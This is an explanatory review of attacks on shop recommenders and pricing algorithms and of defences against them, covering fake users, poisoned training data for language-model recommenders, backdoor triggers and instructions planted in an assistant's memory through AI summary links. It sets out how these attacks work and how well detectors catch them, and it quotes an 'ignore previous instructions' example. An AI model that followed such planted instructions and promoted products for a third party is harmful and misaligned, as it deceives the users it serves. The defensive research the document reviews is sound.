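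Success in such a test is weaker evidence, especially when the attacker didn't know about the defence. A retailer could get better evidence from a copy of its own order data. It would add fake users built to defeat its planned defence, have them promote a few obscure products as well as popular ones, and count how many genuine shoppers are shown those products. It should also check accuracy separately for customers with short histories.

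## Do the defences still work when the recommender is built on a language model?

Researchers developed most of the defences above for recommenders that learn a vector for each shopper and each product. Large platforms now also use language models to recommend products, and the defences only partly carry over to them. Checks on accounts and purchases still matter, because false shopping histories can mislead these models too. But two attacks published in 2026 still worked against the few defences and detectors they were tested on, which did not include adversarial training.

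### Two ways to recommend with a language model

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, name ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus as examples of language-model recommenders already in use. Such recommenders differ in their models' inputs and outputs.

In one design, the retailer gives a language model the titles and descriptions of what a shopper has bought, sometimes with pictures, and the model predicts what the shopper will want next. The retailer usually starts with a ready-made model and *fine-tunes* it, which means training it further on the retailer's own data. Such a model can recommend a new kettle before anybody has bought one, because the kettle's description resembles those of other kettles. Because the model relies on descriptions, rewording one can also change the ranking.

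The other design is a *generative recommender*, which writes out a product's code one token at a time. (A token is the smallest unit that a language model reads or writes, here one part of a code.) The shop first uses a separate model to turn each product's features into a short code. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, tested a system in which a digital caliper has the code 104-186-66 and a digital angle gauge has 104-196-253, so the two measuring tools share their first token. The model reads a shopper's history H as a series of codes and predicts the next one. The probability of a code with tokens c_1, c_2 and c_3 is

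P(c_1 | H) · P(c_2 | H, c_1) · P(c_3 | H, c_1, c_2)

If these three values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the product's probability is 0.18. At each step the system keeps several of the most probable partial codes, then looks up the matching products once the codes are complete. If the training data contains many histories in which people buy a toaster and then a kettle, the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the kettle's code when a history ends with the toaster.

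### What an outsider can change

A merchant can edit the titles, descriptions and images that a text-reading model uses, and customers can add reviews, photographs and false histories. A generative recommender is less exposed to edited product text because the shop uses the text only to compute each product's codes. A rewritten description has no effect until the shop recomputes them. False histories threaten both designs.

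Which defences can help depends on when the text was edited. Cleaning the training data can remove text altered before fine-tuning, but not text that a merchant edits afterwards.

### Words and pictures that change together

In *VENOMREC*, Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of VIP5, a recommender that uses product text, images and shopping histories. Their attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of users, who added false histories and altered text and images for a product that few people had bought. The altered text and images resembled those of bestsellers in the product's category and matched each other.

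On Amazon clothing data, 0.1 per cent was about 39 of 39,387 users. The product appeared in nobody's top 20 recommendations before the attack and in 71.7 per cent of genuine users' top 20 afterwards. The best of ten other attacks reached 13.3 per cent. The top 20 included the product a user chose next for 34.2 per cent of users before the attack and 33.8 per cent afterwards, so a retailer that watched average accuracy would probably not have noticed.

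A model that combines words and pictures has some natural protection, because an accurate picture can outweigh a false description, but this protection fails when an attacker changes both. On the clothing data, the best attack on text alone reached 5.7 per cent of users and the best on pictures alone reached 12.5 per cent. The protection was weaker on toys, where a picture-only attack reached 32 per cent.

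Guan and colleagues tried three defences. AE Filter looks for unusual user histories, LexNorm standardises the text, and Freq-Rarity looks for unusually rare words. The table shows target exposure on the clothing data. The model has more interaction data in the few-shot setting than in the zero-shot setting.

| Defence | Top 5, few-shot | Top 20, few-shot | Top 20, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 71.7% | 73.2% |
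| AE Filter | 11.4% | 71.7% | 72.8% |
| LexNorm | 14.8% | 71.0% | 67.4% |
| Freq-Rarity | 10.0% | 68.2% | 63.6% |

Even with Freq-Rarity, the most effective of the three defences, more than two thirds of users saw the promoted product in the few-shot setting. LexNorm slightly reduced the product's exposure in the top 20 but raised it in the top 5, where shoppers are more likely to look. The attacker did not tailor the attack to these defences, so an adaptive attack could do better.

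None of the defences examined the pictures. The *GuardAgent* paper mentions a framework that reconstructs product images and detects manipulated ones, though it was built for recommenders that use pictures more conventionally. A retailer could also photograph products itself, or train only on pictures it has checked, so that an attacker would have to rely on text and histories. The VENOMREC experiments suggest that this would help but not solve the problem. False histories alone still put the product in 26.7 per cent of users' top 20, with its text and picture unaltered.

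The attack may be weaker in a real shop for two reasons. First, VIP5's accuracy before the attack is unusually high for a catalogue of 23,000 products. It may have ranked only a short list of candidates in the test, which would make the top 20 easier to reach. Second, the attack altered numerical features extracted from the pictures, and it is less certain that an uploaded photograph could have the same effect.

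### False histories in a generative recommender

AlignPoison promotes a product only to shoppers whose latest purchase or click was a particular popular item. It resembles the coattails attack on Taobao. The attacker adds fake shopping histories that contain both products, and uses the recommender's public outputs to choose the other items in them.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two Amazon datasets, covering industrial and office products, and on short videos from MicroLens. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the target's exposure in the top 10, counting only histories that end with the popular item. The researchers adapted the older attacks to the same task.

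| Data | Best older attack, 0.5% false | AlignPoison, 0.5% false | Best older attack, 1% false | AlignPoison, 1% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 22.7 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Simple attacks also worked, so a retailer can't assume that an attacker would need to be sophisticated. On the industrial data, with 1 per cent false histories, listing random products followed by the popular item and the target added 43.3 points. Leaving out the popular item reduced the gain to 0.1 points.

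The effect on the whole shop is smaller than these numbers. If 1 per cent of shoppers have just looked at the toaster, an increase of 36.7 points among them adds about 37 viewers in every 10,000 shoppers. Those viewers would still be valuable to a kettle seller, since people who have just looked at a toaster are likely customers.

The researchers tested whether a retailer could find the fake users, but they did not test a way to repair or protect the recommender. They set FAP, a fake-user detector from 2015, to flag 1 per cent of genuine users. It found between 0 and 1.2 per cent of the fake ones, about as many as flagging accounts at random would have found. A second detector, which looks for unusual patterns inside the model, was worse at distinguishing genuine histories from AlignPoison's than from the bandwagon attack's.

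Limiting how often outsiders can query the recommender would not help much either. On the video data with 0.5 per cent false histories, AlignPoison added 22.5 points when allowed 100 queries and 18.4 when allowed 20.

Accuracy on histories that did not end with the popular item stayed stable on the Amazon data and dropped slightly on the video data. The attack is easier to see if the retailer compares recommendations for the same history before and after retraining. In one example, poisoning moved a metal clamp from outside the top 50 to first place for a shopper who had viewed a digital caliper. A shop could run this comparison for its 500 most popular products and have someone check any obscure item that jumps into the top three. This check would also flag genuine new trends, but the tests did not measure how many.

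### What 250 documents mean for a retailer

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 tampered documents could plant a *backdoor* in language models of every size tested. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears.

Wang, Cui and colleagues describe an attack on a shop's recommender in which the attacker puts a trigger into product descriptions during training. The model learns to recommend products that carry the trigger, whatever the shopper wants.

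If a retailer fine-tunes a model on a million reviews, 250 poisoned ones would be only 0.025 per cent of the total. A filter that catches most of the poisoned reviews may still leave enough for the attack to work. For example, if an attacker submits 2,500 and the filter removes 90 per cent, 250 remain. The ready-made model could also already contain a backdoor, because its developer probably trained it on public text that the retailer cannot practically inspect.

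The study does not show that 250 reviews would promote a kettle, because reviews are usually shorter than documents, purchase histories are a different kind of data, and learning to respond to a trigger is a different task from learning to rank a product highly for everyone. Fewer than 250 false records could still do harm, since VENOMREC needed only about 39 users. Its effect grew steeply with the number of users. The product appeared in the top 5 for about 3 per cent of shoppers when the attacker controlled 0.05 per cent of users, and for 85 per cent when the attacker controlled 0.7 per cent, or about 276 people. Guan and colleagues varied the share within one data set, so the number of users changed with it, and their results can't show which matters more.

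One defence against planted triggers is P-Scanner, a language model fine-tuned on many poisoned product titles to recognise abnormal text. According to the *GuardAgent* paper, detectors of this type mainly catch explicit, unnatural triggers, so they may miss a fluent sentence that serves the same purpose.

### Checking product text after training

A merchant who can't influence the training data can still edit a listing that a trained model will read. The edit may be a deliberate misspelling, a replaced word, a rewritten title or ordinary sales talk. Wang, Cui and colleagues cite an experiment that added claims such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to descriptions. A retailer could remove such claims before the model reads the text and supply its own sales figures instead, though this would not catch subtler wording.

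*GuardAgent* is a detector for edited product text. It uses language models to develop a set of written rules and then applies them:

1. A language model writes a few starting rules, covering signs such as exaggerated claims and false urgency.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo receives a genuine text and a manipulated one, picks the one it considers manipulated, and explains its choice.
3. The system compares the choice with the correct answer and saves any mistake.
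4. After three mistakes, GPT-5 studies what misled the detector in each pair and across all three. It revises the rules to give more weight to signs that the detector missed and less to phrases that are common in honest text.
5. The system stores the revised rules and the labelled examples.
6. To check a new text, it finds the three most similar stored examples and gives them to GPT-5 with the rules. GPT-5 answers yes or no and explains why.

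The next table compares it with three simpler methods on Amazon musical instruments and Yelp businesses. The perplexity detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability.

| Detector | Amazon: recall | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: recall | Yelp: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Similar examples only | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
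| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

Revising the rules seems to help, because the version with fixed rules found fewer manipulated texts on both data sets. GuardAgent did worst when an attacker replaced words with plausible alternatives, especially in Yelp's varied business names. This is a reason to doubt that it would stop VENOMREC, which also makes small, fluent changes to text. GuardAgent does not examine pictures, and its developers did not test it on poisoned training data.

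About half the texts in the test appear to have been manipulated, so GuardAgent's precision of 97 per cent on Amazon would be lower in a normal catalogue, where manipulated text is rarer. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 listings contain manipulated text. At the detection and false-alarm rates measured on Amazon, GuardAgent would find 880 of them and wrongly flag 2,970 honest listings. More than three quarters of the flagged listings would be honest. The developers recommend human review before decisions with serious consequences, which would mean reviewing 3,850 listings.

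The developers give no cost per product. Each check needs an answer from GPT-5, so the total cost depends mostly on how many texts the shop checks. At an assumed price of 1 cent a check, a catalogue of a million products would cost $10,000. If merchants edited 2 per cent of the listings each day, checking only those edits would cost $200 a day. The shop could give the recommender the last approved version of a description while it checks the new one, but this would also delay honest corrections. Using the smaller Qwen3 model might reduce the cost, but it was also worse at detection.

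### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some AI assistants remember a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were exploiting this memory with prompts hidden behind AI summary buttons. Clicking the button opens a link meant to make the user's assistant store an instruction, such as recommending a particular company first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

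This is evidence of commercial use, whereas VENOMREC and AlignPoison are laboratory attacks. However, the figures count attempts, so they don't measure how many assistants stored the instructions or how many purchases changed as a result.

Deleting the stored memory would remove a planted instruction, but retraining the model on cleaner data would not. The firm that runs the assistant could ask users to confirm before saving an instruction that came from a link, and could let them view stored memories. A retailer can add these checks to its own shopping assistant, but not to one that another firm runs.

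A merchant can also try to reach an assistant's memory through a product description, but a retailer's text checks can help. DrunkAgent attacks recommenders that keep a memory in this way. GuardAgent caught every DrunkAgent example in its developers' test, although it had learned from other attacks. The published example is fairly conspicuous because it includes an explicit command to ignore previous instructions, so subtler wording might be harder to catch.

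### Which defences carry over

The next table shows where each defence can act. Few of these combinations have been tested directly, so most entries are inferred from how the defences work.

| Defence | False histories in training | Altered text in training | Text edited after training | Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on accounts and purchases | Yes | Only for customers' reviews | No | No |
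| Fake-user detection | Yes, but weak in the AlignPoison test | Only for customers' reviews | No | No |
| Screening product text | No | Partly | Yes | Only if it arrives in product text |
| Confirming and deleting memories | No | No | No | Yes |

Limits on purchases are less of a deterrent when an attack needs so few accounts. In the earlier example, a seller promoting its own $20 item spent about $6 on each order that the shop would count. Buying the item once from each of 39 accounts would therefore cost about $234. The accounts would need other purchases too, but the total could still be small compared with the value of a place in most shoppers' top 20. Accepting review text and photographs only from buyers who kept the product would have the same limitation.

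Among the methods that reduce the influence of suspicious users, LoRec looks the most suitable for a generative recommender, because it is designed for models that learn from the order of purchases. SemanticShield could audit histories before training in either design. Neither defence has a published result against AlignPoison in the work described here. AlignPoison's histories may look plausible to a language model because the attacker builds them partly from the recommender's own suggestions.

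Adversarial training is harder to transfer. The versions described earlier disturb one vector for each shopper and one for each product, while a generative recommender represents each product as several tokens that other products also use. A retailer would have to disturb the token vectors instead, and doing so to protect one product could affect every product that shares a token with it. The voting method with a proof works with any recommender in principle, but the retailer would have to fine-tune a separate language model for each of many groups of shoppers.

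## How can a shop learn which products to show when some clicks are fake?

A shop that retrains its recommender overnight has time to look for fake users first. Some systems instead update after every visit and use the new estimates to choose what the next visitor sees. These systems have to *exploit*, by showing the products with the best record so far, and *explore*, by showing products they know little about in case those are better. Fake clicks can interfere with both.

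### Why early fakes do the most harm

Suppose genuine shoppers click a steel kettle 10 per cent of the time and a glass one 8 per cent. After 1,000 genuine views of each, the shop has recorded 100 clicks on the steel kettle and 80 on the glass one. Thirty fake visitors then click the glass kettle, which lifts its rate to 110 / 1,030, or about 10.7 per cent, and the shop starts showing it first. After about 350 more genuine views, the rate will, on average, be back down to 10 per cent, and the shop will have lost about seven clicks. If the same thirty had arrived after 10,000 genuine views of each kettle, the glass one would have reached only 8.3 per cent and the order would not have changed.

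Fake visits do lasting harm if they make a shop stop showing the better product. Suppose a steel kettle has had 10 clicks from 100 genuine views, and a glass one has had 8 from 100. Thirty fake visitors then view the steel kettle without clicking, which lowers its rate to 10 / 130, or 7.7 per cent. A shop that always shows the kettle with the higher rate now shows only the glass one, and as long as that kettle's rate stays near 8 per cent, no genuine shopper sees the steel one again. About 20 more genuine views would, on average, restore the steel kettle's lead. If the true click rates are 10 and 8 per cent, the shop loses about 20,000 clicks over a million visits.

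Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated how the timing of an attack changes its effect in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*. Their attacker could falsify 100,000 visits out of a million by hiding clicks on every product except the least attractive. A standard learning method lost about 23,000 clicks when the false visits came in bursts throughout the period, and 134,000 when they all came first. On film data, early attacks did more damage than bursts for only four of the six methods tested.

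### How a standard method settles on a bad ranking

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) is the usual protection against giving up on a product too soon. The shop adds a bonus to each product's click rate and shows the product with the highest total. A common bonus is √(2 ln T / m), where T is the planned number of visits and m is the number of times shoppers have seen the product. If T is a million, the steel kettle's bonus after 130 views is 46 percentage points, so the shop would keep showing it and genuine shoppers' clicks would correct its record.

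*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) proves that a larger attack can still defeat UCB. In its model, a genuine shopper starts at the top of a list and clicks the first product that appeals. After rejecting a product, the shopper either leaves or looks at the next one. If the two kettles fill the first two places and 30 per cent of shoppers leave after each product they reject, 41 in 100 reach the third product. The shop sees which product each visitor clicked, or how far down the list a visitor looked before leaving without a click. It earns one unit per genuine click, so the best ranking runs from the highest true click rate to the lowest. Up to C visitors are fake. They may behave in any way, and the shop can't tell them from genuine shoppers.

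The proof uses two products and shoppers who look only at the top place. Every genuine shopper who sees product A clicks it, and half of those who see product B click it. With a million visits planned, the attack takes about 760 fake visitors:

1. The first 380 click nothing. The shop tries both products equally, so each now has about 190 views and no clicks.
2. The next 380 click B whenever it is on top and never click A.
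3. The fake visitors leave.

With the bonus given above, A's total is now about 0.38. B's click rate is higher than that and settles at its true value of 0.5, so the shop never shows A again and loses half a click on every remaining visit. Faking clicks on B alone would not have worked, because genuine shoppers would have corrected its rate, as they did for the glass kettle.

### When the shop knows how many visits are fake

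Golrezaei and colleagues offer a repair called Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), which needs to know the corruption budget C. It compares products in pairs and decides that product i is worse than product j only if

r_i + w_i ≤ r_j − w_j, where w_i = √(ln(2nT/δ) / m_i) + C / m_i

Here r_i is the recorded click rate, n is the number of products and δ is a small error probability, which the method sets to 1/(nT). The first part of the margin w_i allows for chance, and the second allows for the most that C fake visitors could have shifted the rate. Thirty fake visitors could shift it by at most 3 percentage points after 1,000 views and 0.3 points after 10,000.

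FAR builds a list by repeatedly picking a product that it has not found to be worse than any other unplaced product. If several qualify, it picks the one with the fewest views. This prevents lock-in, because a product that fake visitors have ignored keeps returning to the top until the evidence against it is strong enough to hold even with C fake visitors.

FAR learns slowly. With two kettles and a million visits, it needs about 303,000 views of each to establish that a 10 per cent click rate beats 8 per cent. It would need 297,000 even if C were zero, so nearly all the delay comes from its cautious allowance for chance.

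The regret, counted in genuine clicks, is

R_T = O(n²C + sum over all pairs of ln(nT) / Δ_ij)

where Δ_ij is the difference between two products' true click rates and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". Each extra fake visitor therefore adds a limited loss, however long the shop runs. The limit is generous, though. The constants in the proof allow up to 361 lost clicks per fake visitor when there are ten products, so at a million visits the guarantee is empty once about 2,800 visitors, or 0.28 per cent, are fake.

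### When the shop doesn't know

A second method, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), needs no estimate of C. It adapts an idea that Lykouris and colleagues developed for simpler bandit problems. FORC runs about log₂ T copies of the ranking method in parallel, or 20 for a million visits. Each copy is called a level. Level 1 handles about half the visits, level 2 a quarter, level 3 an eighth and so on. If 1,000 of the million visitors are fake, level 10 will handle about one of them.

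The higher levels are reliable but receive few visitors, so FORC shares information between levels. When it finds at a higher level that one product beats another, it applies that finding to every lower level. If this creates a contradiction at a level, such as A beating B and B beating A, FORC discards that level and all those below it. It also passes observations upwards, giving them less weight at higher levels so that the fakes among them do little harm.

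The regret of FORC is

R_T = O((n²C + ln T) × sum over all pairs of ln(nT) / Δ_ij)

This bound multiplies C by the sum over pairs instead of adding it. For ten products and a million visits, a single pair whose click rates differ by two percentage points contributes about 800 to that sum. Not knowing C therefore makes the bound much larger, especially when products have similar click rates.

The simulation used ten products and two million visitors, who looked at four positions at most. About 20,000 fake visitors, concentrated at the start, promoted the sixth and seventh best products and ignored the rivals. UCB quickly put the promoted products in the top four and left them there. FAR and FORC lost more clicks at first but eventually found the right order, and FORC did better than FAR. In one run, level 1 still ranked the promoted products first after 50,000 visits. By 150,000 visits, level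 4 had found that the best product beat the sixth, and the resulting contradiction eliminated level 1.

In this test, 1 per cent of visitors are fake, which is far above the level at which FAR's guarantee becomes meaningless, so the simulation is the only evidence that FAR works at that level. Golrezaei and colleagues also note that all three methods would do better if the fake visitors came later and always clicked.

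### A cheaper way to tolerate unknown fakes

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) presents M²UCB-V, a method in which fake clicks add to the regret instead of multiplying it. Its regret is O(nC + n ln T / Δ), where n is the number of products, C is the amount of corruption, T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the smallest gap between a product that belongs on the list and one that doesn't. The method sorts each product's views into random blocks, records whether most views in each block led to a click, and estimates the product's click rate from the share of blocks where they did. A few fake clicks scattered across the blocks rarely change a majority.

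They tested it on lists of ten, with click rates derived from data on Yelp restaurants, films and musicians. Up to 25 per cent of the 40,000 visits were false, and these all came before the real ones. M²UCB-V lost the fewest clicks on restaurants and films whenever at least 5 per cent of visits were false. For musicians, CascadeRAC, a method by Xie and colleagues that also works when C is unknown, did slightly better when at least 20 per cent were false. However, CascadeRAC was the worst method tested when there were no false visits, which is a serious drawback for a shop that is seldom attacked.

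M²UCB-V may work less well for ordinary shops than these results suggest. If shoppers click a product 10 per cent of the time, only about 3 in 10,000 blocks of 11 views will contain a majority of clicks, which gives the method little information.

### Choosing which products to display at all

A shop with room for only K of its n products must choose an *assortment*, the set it displays. Products in the same assortment compete for each purchase. Chen, Krishnamurthy and Wang (2019), in *Robust Dynamic Assortment Optimization in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, use a standard model in which an ordinary customer buys product i with probability

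v_i / (1 + sum of v_j over the displayed products)

and otherwise buys nothing. The shop knows how much revenue each sale brings but must learn the appeal v of each product. If a kettle has v = 0.2 and a toaster 0.3, 13 per cent of customers buy the kettle. Adding a teapot with v = 0.5 reduces that to 10 per cent.

Up to a fraction ε of the T customers are outliers, who may choose in any way and adapt to what the shop has done. They could be fake buyers or just holiday shoppers with unusual tastes.

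UCB fails here because its margins are too narrow to allow for outliers. *Thompson sampling* randomly draws a plausible appeal for each product and displays the assortment that looks best under those draws. It fails because it updates its estimates too quickly. Early outliers can make either method favour the wrong products. The earlier versions also kept the same assortment on display until a visitor bought nothing, so a single fake visitor could end a measurement early.

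The repair by Chen and colleagues works in periods of doubling length:

1. For each product still under consideration, find the most profitable assortment that includes it, using the current estimates.
2. Drop a product if even its best assortment earns clearly less than the best one overall. The margin assumes that all εT outliers might have arrived during the last period.
3. For each customer in the new period, pick one of the remaining products at random and display its assortment. Count how many customers buy that product and how many buy nothing.
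4. At the end of the period, estimate the product's appeal by dividing the first count by the second. Then start new counts and return to step 1.

Because the counts restart, early fake clicks can't directly distort later estimates. They could still lead the shop to drop a good product permanently, so the margin has to be wide.

If the shop knows ε, or a safe upper limit on it, and ε is below roughly 1/K³, the regret is

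O(εK²T ln T + √(KnT ln³ T))

Some loss proportional to εT is unavoidable. If two markets have different best assortments, but the first εT customers are outliers who behave identically in both, no method can distinguish the markets until those customers have gone.

If ε is unknown, the shop can run several versions that assume contamination rates of 100, 50, 25 per cent and so on. Most customers go to the versions that assume low rates, since those learn fastest. If results from a more cautious version show that an assortment used by one of these faster versions is clearly poor, the shop drops the lowest assumed rate and starts again. The regret still grows in proportion to εT + √(nT), but the multiplier is an unspecified power of K and ln(nT), so the theorem doesn't show how much regret not knowing ε adds.

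In the simulations, outliers made up the first 5 or 10 per cent of customers and wanted expensive products that nobody else would buy. The average loss per customer under the new robust methods settled between 0.02 and 0.06. UCB and Thompson sampling lost more, and their average loss did not shrink as the number of customers grew. But the best assortment could have earned at most 0.16 per customer, so even the robust methods lost at least an eighth of the possible revenue. The guarantee is uninformative at these contamination rates, because with ten products on display (K = 10) and ε at 5 per cent, εK² is already 5 and the bound exceeds all the revenue the shop could earn.

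### Do the assumptions fit a shop?

The theorems are most useful when the number of fakes is limited. If 1 per cent of visits are fake, C rises by 10,000 with every million visits, and the loss the theorems allow rises too. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that works against any learning method under a general model of clicking, using a number of fake clicks that grows more slowly than the number of visits. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow greater losses as C rises.

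The methods also assume that tastes stay the same. FAR never withdraws a finding that one product beats another, so if it learns in July that sun cream beats umbrellas, it will still rank sun cream higher in November. A shop could restart the learning each season, but each restart would give attackers another early period to exploit.

Shoppers who look at a grid of pictures may not scan it in order, and the shop may not know which products they saw. The guarantees for FAR, FORC and M²UCB-V rely on shoppers scanning in order, but attacks don't. Zuo and colleagues can also mislead UCB when the chance of seeing a product depends only on its position. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) reports similar success using false clicks against two representative learning methods.

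None of the papers proposing these defences reports a trial in a working shop. Some use real ratings, but the clicks are simulated. Replaying a shop's old records would not fully substitute for a trial, because they don't show what shoppers would have clicked if the products had been in a different order. A shop could get better evidence by trying a robust method on a small share of live visits and adding fake clicks only to a simulation built from the results.

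## How can a pricing algorithm learn from sales records that may be false?

A shop that sets prices from live sales has much the same problem as one that ranks products from live clicks, but it has thousands of possible prices and can't test each one often. It learns quickly by using each shopper's decision to rule out many prices at once. If a shopper refuses to pay £50, there seems little point in trying £60. A single false refusal can therefore rule out the best price.

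### How one false answer traps a search

In the simplest pricing model, every shopper will pay up to the same unknown amount v*, called the *valuation*, and in each round the seller learns only whether one shopper bought. Prices run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest price the seller would consider. If that price is £100 and the valuation of a kettle is 0.62, every shopper will pay up to £62 for it.

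*Binary search* tests the price in the middle of the range and keeps the half that fits the answer, which is either a sale or no sale. A sale at 0.50 narrows the range to between 0.50 and 1, and no sale at 0.75 then narrows it to between 0.50 and 0.75. After 14 honest answers the range is narrower than a penny, and the seller charges the price at its lower end from then on.

Now suppose the first visitor is fake and leaves without buying at 0.50. The search keeps the range from 0 to 0.50 and tests 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. Genuine shoppers buy at all these prices, so the search climbs back towards 0.50 but never tries it again. Every later answer is true, and none contradicts the false one. The seller loses about 0.12 a round, or 1,200 over 10,000 rounds. For the kettle, that is £120,000 out of a possible £620,000.

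A fake order can do even more damage. If an attacker buys at 0.75 and later cancels, the search settles at 0.75 and the retailer sells nothing. A person would soon notice the lack of sales, but a kettle that sells steadily at £50 looks like a success.

When all the answers are honest, sellers can do better than binary search by taking into account that a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses only a little revenue. Kleinberg and Leighton's 2003 method raises the price in small steps, and its regret over T rounds grows only as log log T. For a million rounds, log log T is about 4, compared with about 20 for log T. *Robust Contextual Pricing* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can keep this slow growth and also limit the damage to a fixed amount per false answer.

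### A search that can go back

Kalupahana and colleagues give up some of that speed and return to binary search, adding checks that let it correct itself:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 1.
2. Offer the price at the lower end of the range, then the price at the upper end. There should be a sale at the lower price and none at the upper. (The checks at 0 and 1 pass by default, so the seller can skip them.)
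3. If either answer is wrong, go back to the previous, wider range and return to step 2.
4. If both are right, offer the middle price and keep the half that fits the answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the range is no wider than 1/T. Then commit to the lower end, with some further checks.

With the kettle, a false refusal at 0.50 again sends the search into the range from 0 to 0.50. This time the seller checks the upper end, and a genuine shopper buys at 0.50, so the search returns to the full range. It offers 0.50 again, gets a sale and moves to the range from 0.50 to 1. The range then narrows to 0.50–0.75, 0.50–0.625, 0.5625–0.625 and so on, until the lower end is within a penny of £62. The false answer makes the seller offer 0.50 two extra times, which costs 0.24 instead of 1,200.

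An attacker who wants to keep the search below 0.50 has to falsify the check at 0.50 at every step, because 0.50 remains the upper end of each range. Kalupahana and colleagues build a proof on this by counting how many steps, including any steps back, separate the search from the correct final range. That distance falls by one after a step with only honest answers and rises by at most one after a step with a false answer. The search starts about log T steps away and tests at most three prices per step, so each false answer adds only a few rounds, however long the shop runs.

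### How many checks to make before committing

The final range could still be wrong, so the seller keeps checking it. If the seller knows the corruption budget C, it offers the prices at both ends repeatedly until the range has passed C + 1 checks. A wrong range needs at least one false answer to pass each check, and at most C answers are false, so the range must then be right. The seller charges the lower end from then on. Later answers, true or false, have no effect, so this version would miss a genuine rise in what shoppers will pay.

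If the seller doesn't know C, it can't tell when to stop. It works in pairs of rounds, always offering the lower end in the first round. In the second, it offers the upper end with probability

min(4 ln(T/δ) / s, 1)

and the lower end otherwise. Here s counts how many pairs this range has been through, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A refusal at the lower end or a sale at the upper end sends the search back. After a sale at the upper end, the seller also reduces s, so it will check that range more often if it returns there. The longer a range survives, the more likely it is to be right, or else the attacker has spent a lot of the budget defending it.

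In this model, the attacker chooses which rounds to attack before the seller draws the price. A fake visitor might instead see the price first and lie only when lying is useful. The model covers that case only if C counts every fake visitor, including those who answer truthfully.

In an honest market, every check at the upper end loses a sale. The table shows the expected loss for the kettle over 10,000 rounds, in which the seller could earn at most 6,200. The second row assumes a known budget of 30, and the third assumes a δ of 1 per cent.

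| Method | All answers honest | One false refusal at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain binary search | 3 | 1,200 |
| With checks, C known | 30 | 31 |
| With checks, C unknown | 200 | 200 |

When the seller knows C, the checks cost about 0.4 per cent of revenue, which seems reasonable for avoiding a loss of almost a fifth. Not knowing C raises the cost to about 3 per cent, because the seller makes roughly 300 checks at the upper end after the search instead of 31. A seller who sets C at 300 to be safe also makes about 300 of these checks, at about the same cost, while one who sets it too low loses the guarantee.

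### What the bounds promise

The regret is O(C + log T) if the seller knows C and O(C + log² T) if it doesn't. In both cases, false answers add to the regret the seller would have without them instead of multiplying it. Earlier methods for an unknown C multiplied C by a quantity that grew with T, so the same 30 false answers could add more regret over a longer season.

The first result is a smaller advance than the second. In 1980, Rivest and colleagues published a method for finding a number by asking questions when up to C answers are lies. Kalupahana and colleagues show that this method also gives O(C + log T) for pricing, but only when C is known.

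As with assortments, some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose the valuation is either 1/3 or 2/3, and in the second case an attacker falsifies the first C answers so that they match the answers in the first case. A seller who follows a fixed rule will charge the same prices for those C answers in both cases. Any price above 1/3 loses a sale worth 1/3 if the valuation is 1/3, and any price of 1/3 or less gives up at least 1/3 if the valuation is 2/3. The losses in the two cases therefore add up to at least C/3, so the seller loses at least C/6 in one of them. With 30 false answers, that is 5, or £500 for the kettle.

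The upper bounds are much looser. With C known, the constants in the proofs add up to at most

5 log₂ T + 19C + 3

For 10,000 rounds and 30 false answers this is about 640, or a tenth of the kettle's possible revenue, so the guarantee is useful. With C unknown and δ at 1 per cent, the same calculation gives about 4,500 plus 380 for each false answer, which exceeds the kettle's entire possible revenue after five false answers. At a million rounds the guarantee is useful up to about 1,600 false answers, or 0.16 per cent of rounds. The method will probably do far better in practice, as the kettle example suggests, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

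### Prices that depend on the product

A shop with hundreds of kettles can't run a separate search for each. In *contextual pricing*, the seller assumes that a product's valuation is a weighted sum of its features and learns the weights. If shoppers pay £20 per litre of capacity and £15 extra for steel, a 1.7-litre steel kettle is worth £49. With d features, the valuation in round t is

v_t = θ_1 u_1 + θ_2 u_2 + … + θ_d u_d

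where u lists the features of the product on offer and θ the unknown weights.

Each accurate sales record lets the seller rule out every set of feature weights that contradicts it. A false record may lead the seller to rule out the correct weights, and later records don't show which one was false. Going back a step doesn't solve this, because the next product has different features and its price tests a different combination of weights.

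*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to handle arbitrary false answers in this setting, whether they come from attackers or from customers who behave unpredictably. If at most C answers are false, the true weights contradict at most C answers. The seller can therefore keep every set of weights that contradicts C or fewer, and discard others only when it has enough answers to do so safely. When C is unknown, the method runs several copies in parallel, much as FORC does for rankings. The method no longer assumes that every shopper follows the model, but its regret grows as d³C log² T, and its computing time grows faster than any fixed power of T. The paper also gives a simpler and faster method, but it doesn't work for pricing, where a tiny overestimate loses the whole sale.

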